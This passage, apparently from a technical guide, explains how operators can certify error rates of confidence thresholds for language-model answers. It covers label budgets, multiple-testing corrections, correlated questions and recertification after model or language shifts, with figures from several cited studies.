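2. On the calibration third, it tests the survivors, about 16 on average, with a Bonferroni correction.
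3. On the test third, it measures the coverage and error rate of the schedule it selected.

| Error target | Repeats that certified a schedule | Average coverage in those repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 of 20 | none |
| 1% | 5 of 20 | 79.3% |
| 1.5% | 10 of 20 | 76.3% |
| 2% | 13 of 20 | 78.2% |

Coverage at the 1.5% target is 38.2% when failed repeats count as zero, about half the 76.1% in the main comparison. The process reward model, given 508 candidate rules under the same protocol, was certified in 8 repeats and averaged 25.7% coverage.

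Most of the failures occurred because the calibration third was small, with about 694 answers on average. With 16 rules at a 1.5% target, a schedule needs 382 accepted answers to pass if none are wrong and 528 if one is. A schedule that accepts three quarters of the answers accepts about 520, so it fails if even one of them is wrong.

Across all targets and ways of selecting a schedule, 9 of 56 certified selections had an error rate above their target on the test thirds. The excess was statistically significant for 2 of the 9, compared with about 3 expected by chance alone. In the ten repeats that certified at 1.5%, the combined test error rate was 0.63%.

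Lee and colleagues chose 1.5% as their main target after seeing results on the same answers, because it was the strictest level at which half of these repeats certified. An operator who loosens the target until something passes is also choosing it from results, and has to do so on the comparison set or count each target tried as another test.

### Sharing labels between training, comparing and certifying

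A trained score needs labels for training as well as for comparison and certification. Certification needs separate labels, but training and comparison can share labels through five-fold cross-validation, which scores each answer with a probe that wasn't trained on it. These scores can then be compared with untrained scores on the same answers. Phillips and colleagues used cross-validation to choose their probes' layers, using only the training labels.

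Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how much certified coverage a given number of labels yields. They tested nine confidence scores on five open models that answer questions about medical images, with a 20% error target, δ at 5% and a correction for 100 thresholds. In one arm, they used all the labels to set a threshold on a probe trained on everyday photographs. In the other, they used half the labels to train a new probe on the medical questions and the other half to certify its threshold.

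| Question set | Labels | All labels on the threshold | Half on a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (radiology), five models together | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| PATH-VQA (pathology), five models together | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |
| SLAKE, one model | 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% |

The first two rows don't describe a real deployment, because one guarantee covers five models whose accuracy ranges from 31% to 72%. The last row is closer to an operator's situation. The existing probe ranked that model's answers well, and training a new one left 250 labels for certification. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that using labels only to set the threshold won most often when the existing score was strong and few labels were available.

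An untrained score uses no labels before certification, and it can certify more answers than a trained probe even with a lower AUROC. Before any medical training, the best-ranking probe on SLAKE had an AUROC of 0.695 and certified 6.0% of the answers, while mean token log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.659 and certified 11.5%. An accurate model also leaves a probe few mistakes to learn from. At a 4% error rate, 1,000 labels include about 40 mistakes.

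In this study, neither approach certified a threshold at a 5% error target with any label budget, or at 10% for the five models together. Thresholds that met the 20% target on the calibration labels but were not certified had error rates above 20% on test questions in 14 of 36 cases, compared with 1 of 20 for certified thresholds.

A threshold that just meets its target error rate on labeled data exceeds that rate on new data about half the time, even with several hundred labels. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three commercial interfaces classify 1,000 requests to a digital assistant in each of 51 languages. They fitted thresholds to a 5% error rate on half the requests. On the other half, the error rate exceeded 5% in 49% to 53% of cases, although it averaged only 5.1% to 5.2%. Fixed-sequence testing certified thresholds for most languages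 on only two of the three interfaces, and only with at least 300 labels per language.

Proving which score is best takes more labels than most operators have. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) made 108 comparisons between selective predictors on fixed pools of data. Labelling 10% of the pool could not have settled any of the comparisons, and labelling 20% could have settled at most 12. With 80% labelled, the paper's method proved an exact winner in 30 comparisons, and in 76 it proved that a candidate was within 0.005 of the best. An operator can treat close scores as tied and use the one that takes less compute, since the error-rate guarantee holds for either.

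### An illustrative plan for 1,000 labels

This plan uses invented figures to show the arithmetic. The operator wants α = δ = 5%, the model is right about 70% of the time, and the candidates are four untrained scores and a regression that combines them.

1. Compute every score on a few thousand unlabelled questions. This shows the coverage of any threshold without spending a label, and it exposes scores that tie at the top.
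2. Label 400 randomly chosen questions. They give the model's accuracy and so its coverage ceiling. If the ceiling is too low to be useful, stop and save the other 600 labels.
3. Fit the combined score on those 400 by cross-validation. That is more than Chauhan and colleagues' regressions needed for most short answers.
4. For each score, find the threshold with the most coverage at an error rate of about 2%. A threshold at 5% would almost certainly fail certification.
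5. Freeze the best score and its threshold.
6. Draw new questions, run the frozen rule on them, and label only the answers that clear the threshold, until the remaining 600 labels are used up.

The last step is valid because the exact test uses only the number of accepted answers and the number of errors among them. Suppose the frozen threshold covers 40% of questions with a true error rate of 2%. The chance that it passes depends heavily on how the operator spends the labels:

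| Use of the 1,000 labels | Accepted answers with labels | Errors allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on random questions, correcting for 25 rules | 400 | 8 | 59% |
| 400 to compare, 600 on random questions | 240 | 6 | 79% |
| 400 to compare, 600 on accepted answers only | 600 | 20 | 99% |

To get 600 accepted answers, the system has to process about 1,500 new questions, which takes computing time but no extra marking. Marking only accepted answers saves little if collecting the questions is the expensive part. Labels on accepted answers alone also can't be used later to compare rankings.

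The comparison is the least reliable part of the plan. At 40% coverage, 160 of the 400 comparison answers clear the threshold. If the true error rate is 2%, those 160 answers include at most one error 17% of the time and six or more 10% of the time. The operator can therefore easily pick a slightly worse score and lose some coverage, but the guarantee still holds because certification uses separate labels.

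If the winner fails, testing the runner-up on the same 600 labels counts as a second test. An operator who wants a fallback can split δ in advance, for example 4% for the winner and 1% for the runner-up, and label the answers that either rule accepts.

### Repeated and related questions

All these counts assume independent questions. Real collections often contain paraphrases, questions written from one template, or several questions about one document, and a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together. A standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the loss. N labels in groups of size g, where errors in the same group have correlation ρ, are worth about

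N / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At the ρ of 0.45 in Lee and colleagues' data, 1,000 labels made up of five questions on each of 200 documents are worth about 357. This helps with planning, but it doesn't give a valid certificate.

Treating grouped answers as independent can void the guarantee. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five answers to each question, one from each model. When they treated all the answers as independent, one probe certified 26.9% of the SLAKE answers at a 20% target error rate, but the error rate on test questions was 20.9%. When they treated the question as the unit, the same probe certified 6.0%, with an error rate of 9.1%. SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image. With the image as the unit, which is the right choice if users will bring new images, no score certified any answers without medical training labels.

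The simplest valid method is to keep one randomly chosen answer from each group, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* does when it sets thresholds with one response per calibration question. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, an error bound computed this way held at its stated confidence, while the coverage of a bound that treated all answers as independent fell below the stated level as the correlation rose. But the method rarely certified anything at 1.5%. In the 300 trials where the Bonferroni test certified nothing, fixed-sequence testing, in an order they chose from other data, succeeded in at most 23.

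Related questions must also stay on the same side of any split. If paraphrases of one question appear in both the training and certification sets, a probe can learn the answer from the first set and be scored on it in the second.

### When to redo the comparison

A new model or prompt produces new answers, so the old right-or-wrong marks no longer apply. The operator can keep the questions and any reference answers, and a program can mark the new answers against those references. If people marked the old answers by hand, they need to mark the new ones too. The old threshold is unsafe until the new answers are marked, because the distribution of scores may also have changed. Salem and colleagues restored their guarantees by recalibrating after a change of prompt.

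A change in the question mix leaves the marks correct but makes the sample unrepresentative, and it can reverse the order of the scores. Lee and colleagues measured how often their checks agreed with right and wrong answers on three sets of mathematics problems. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the ratio that decides which targets a check can meet:

| Check | Competition problems | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Harder problems (Minerva) |
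|---|---|---|---|
| Re-solve with the 8B model | 8.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Re-solve with the 1.7B model | 7.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Backward probe with the 8B model | 6.5 | 6.0 | 2.4 |

The best check on competition problems has the lowest ratio on the other two sets. The Minerva figures come from only 272 answers, so the ranking of the checks there is uncertain, but the overall drop is large. Accuracy on that set is 62.5%, so a 5% error target requires a ratio of 11.4, which none of these checks reaches with a single attempt.

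The right threshold for the same score can also vary widely by language. For OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Yao and colleagues found that the threshold that kept errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94. In small samples, the threshold fitted on English requests gave no errors on held-out English requests, but 7% on Javanese and 8% on Welsh. An operator who certifies on mostly English questions should therefore recertify if many users start writing in other languages.

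Trained scores are probably the most sensitive to such changes. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo et al., 2026) studied detectors of reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. Every detector lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when the subject, the model or the language changed, and detectors trained on open models did worst on models available only through an API. This evidence is indirect, since the task differs from predicting wrong answers. Over 80% of the changes in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, so a small drop in a score after an update may also be due to chance.

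An operator can monitor coverage without any labels. If coverage at a frozen threshold suddenly rises or falls sharply, the model or the questions have probably changed. After a small change, the response that needs the fewest labels is to certify the same score and threshold again on fresh labels. If that fails, or coverage is now too low, the operator needs to compare the scores again.

Each new certificate adds a chance of failure. If the monthly samples are independent, twelve monthly certificates at δ = 5% leave up to a 46% chance that at least one is wrong. Using a twelfth of δ each month keeps the risk over the year to 5%, but it raises the minimum number of error-free accepted answers needed to certify an error rate of at most 5% from 59 to 107.
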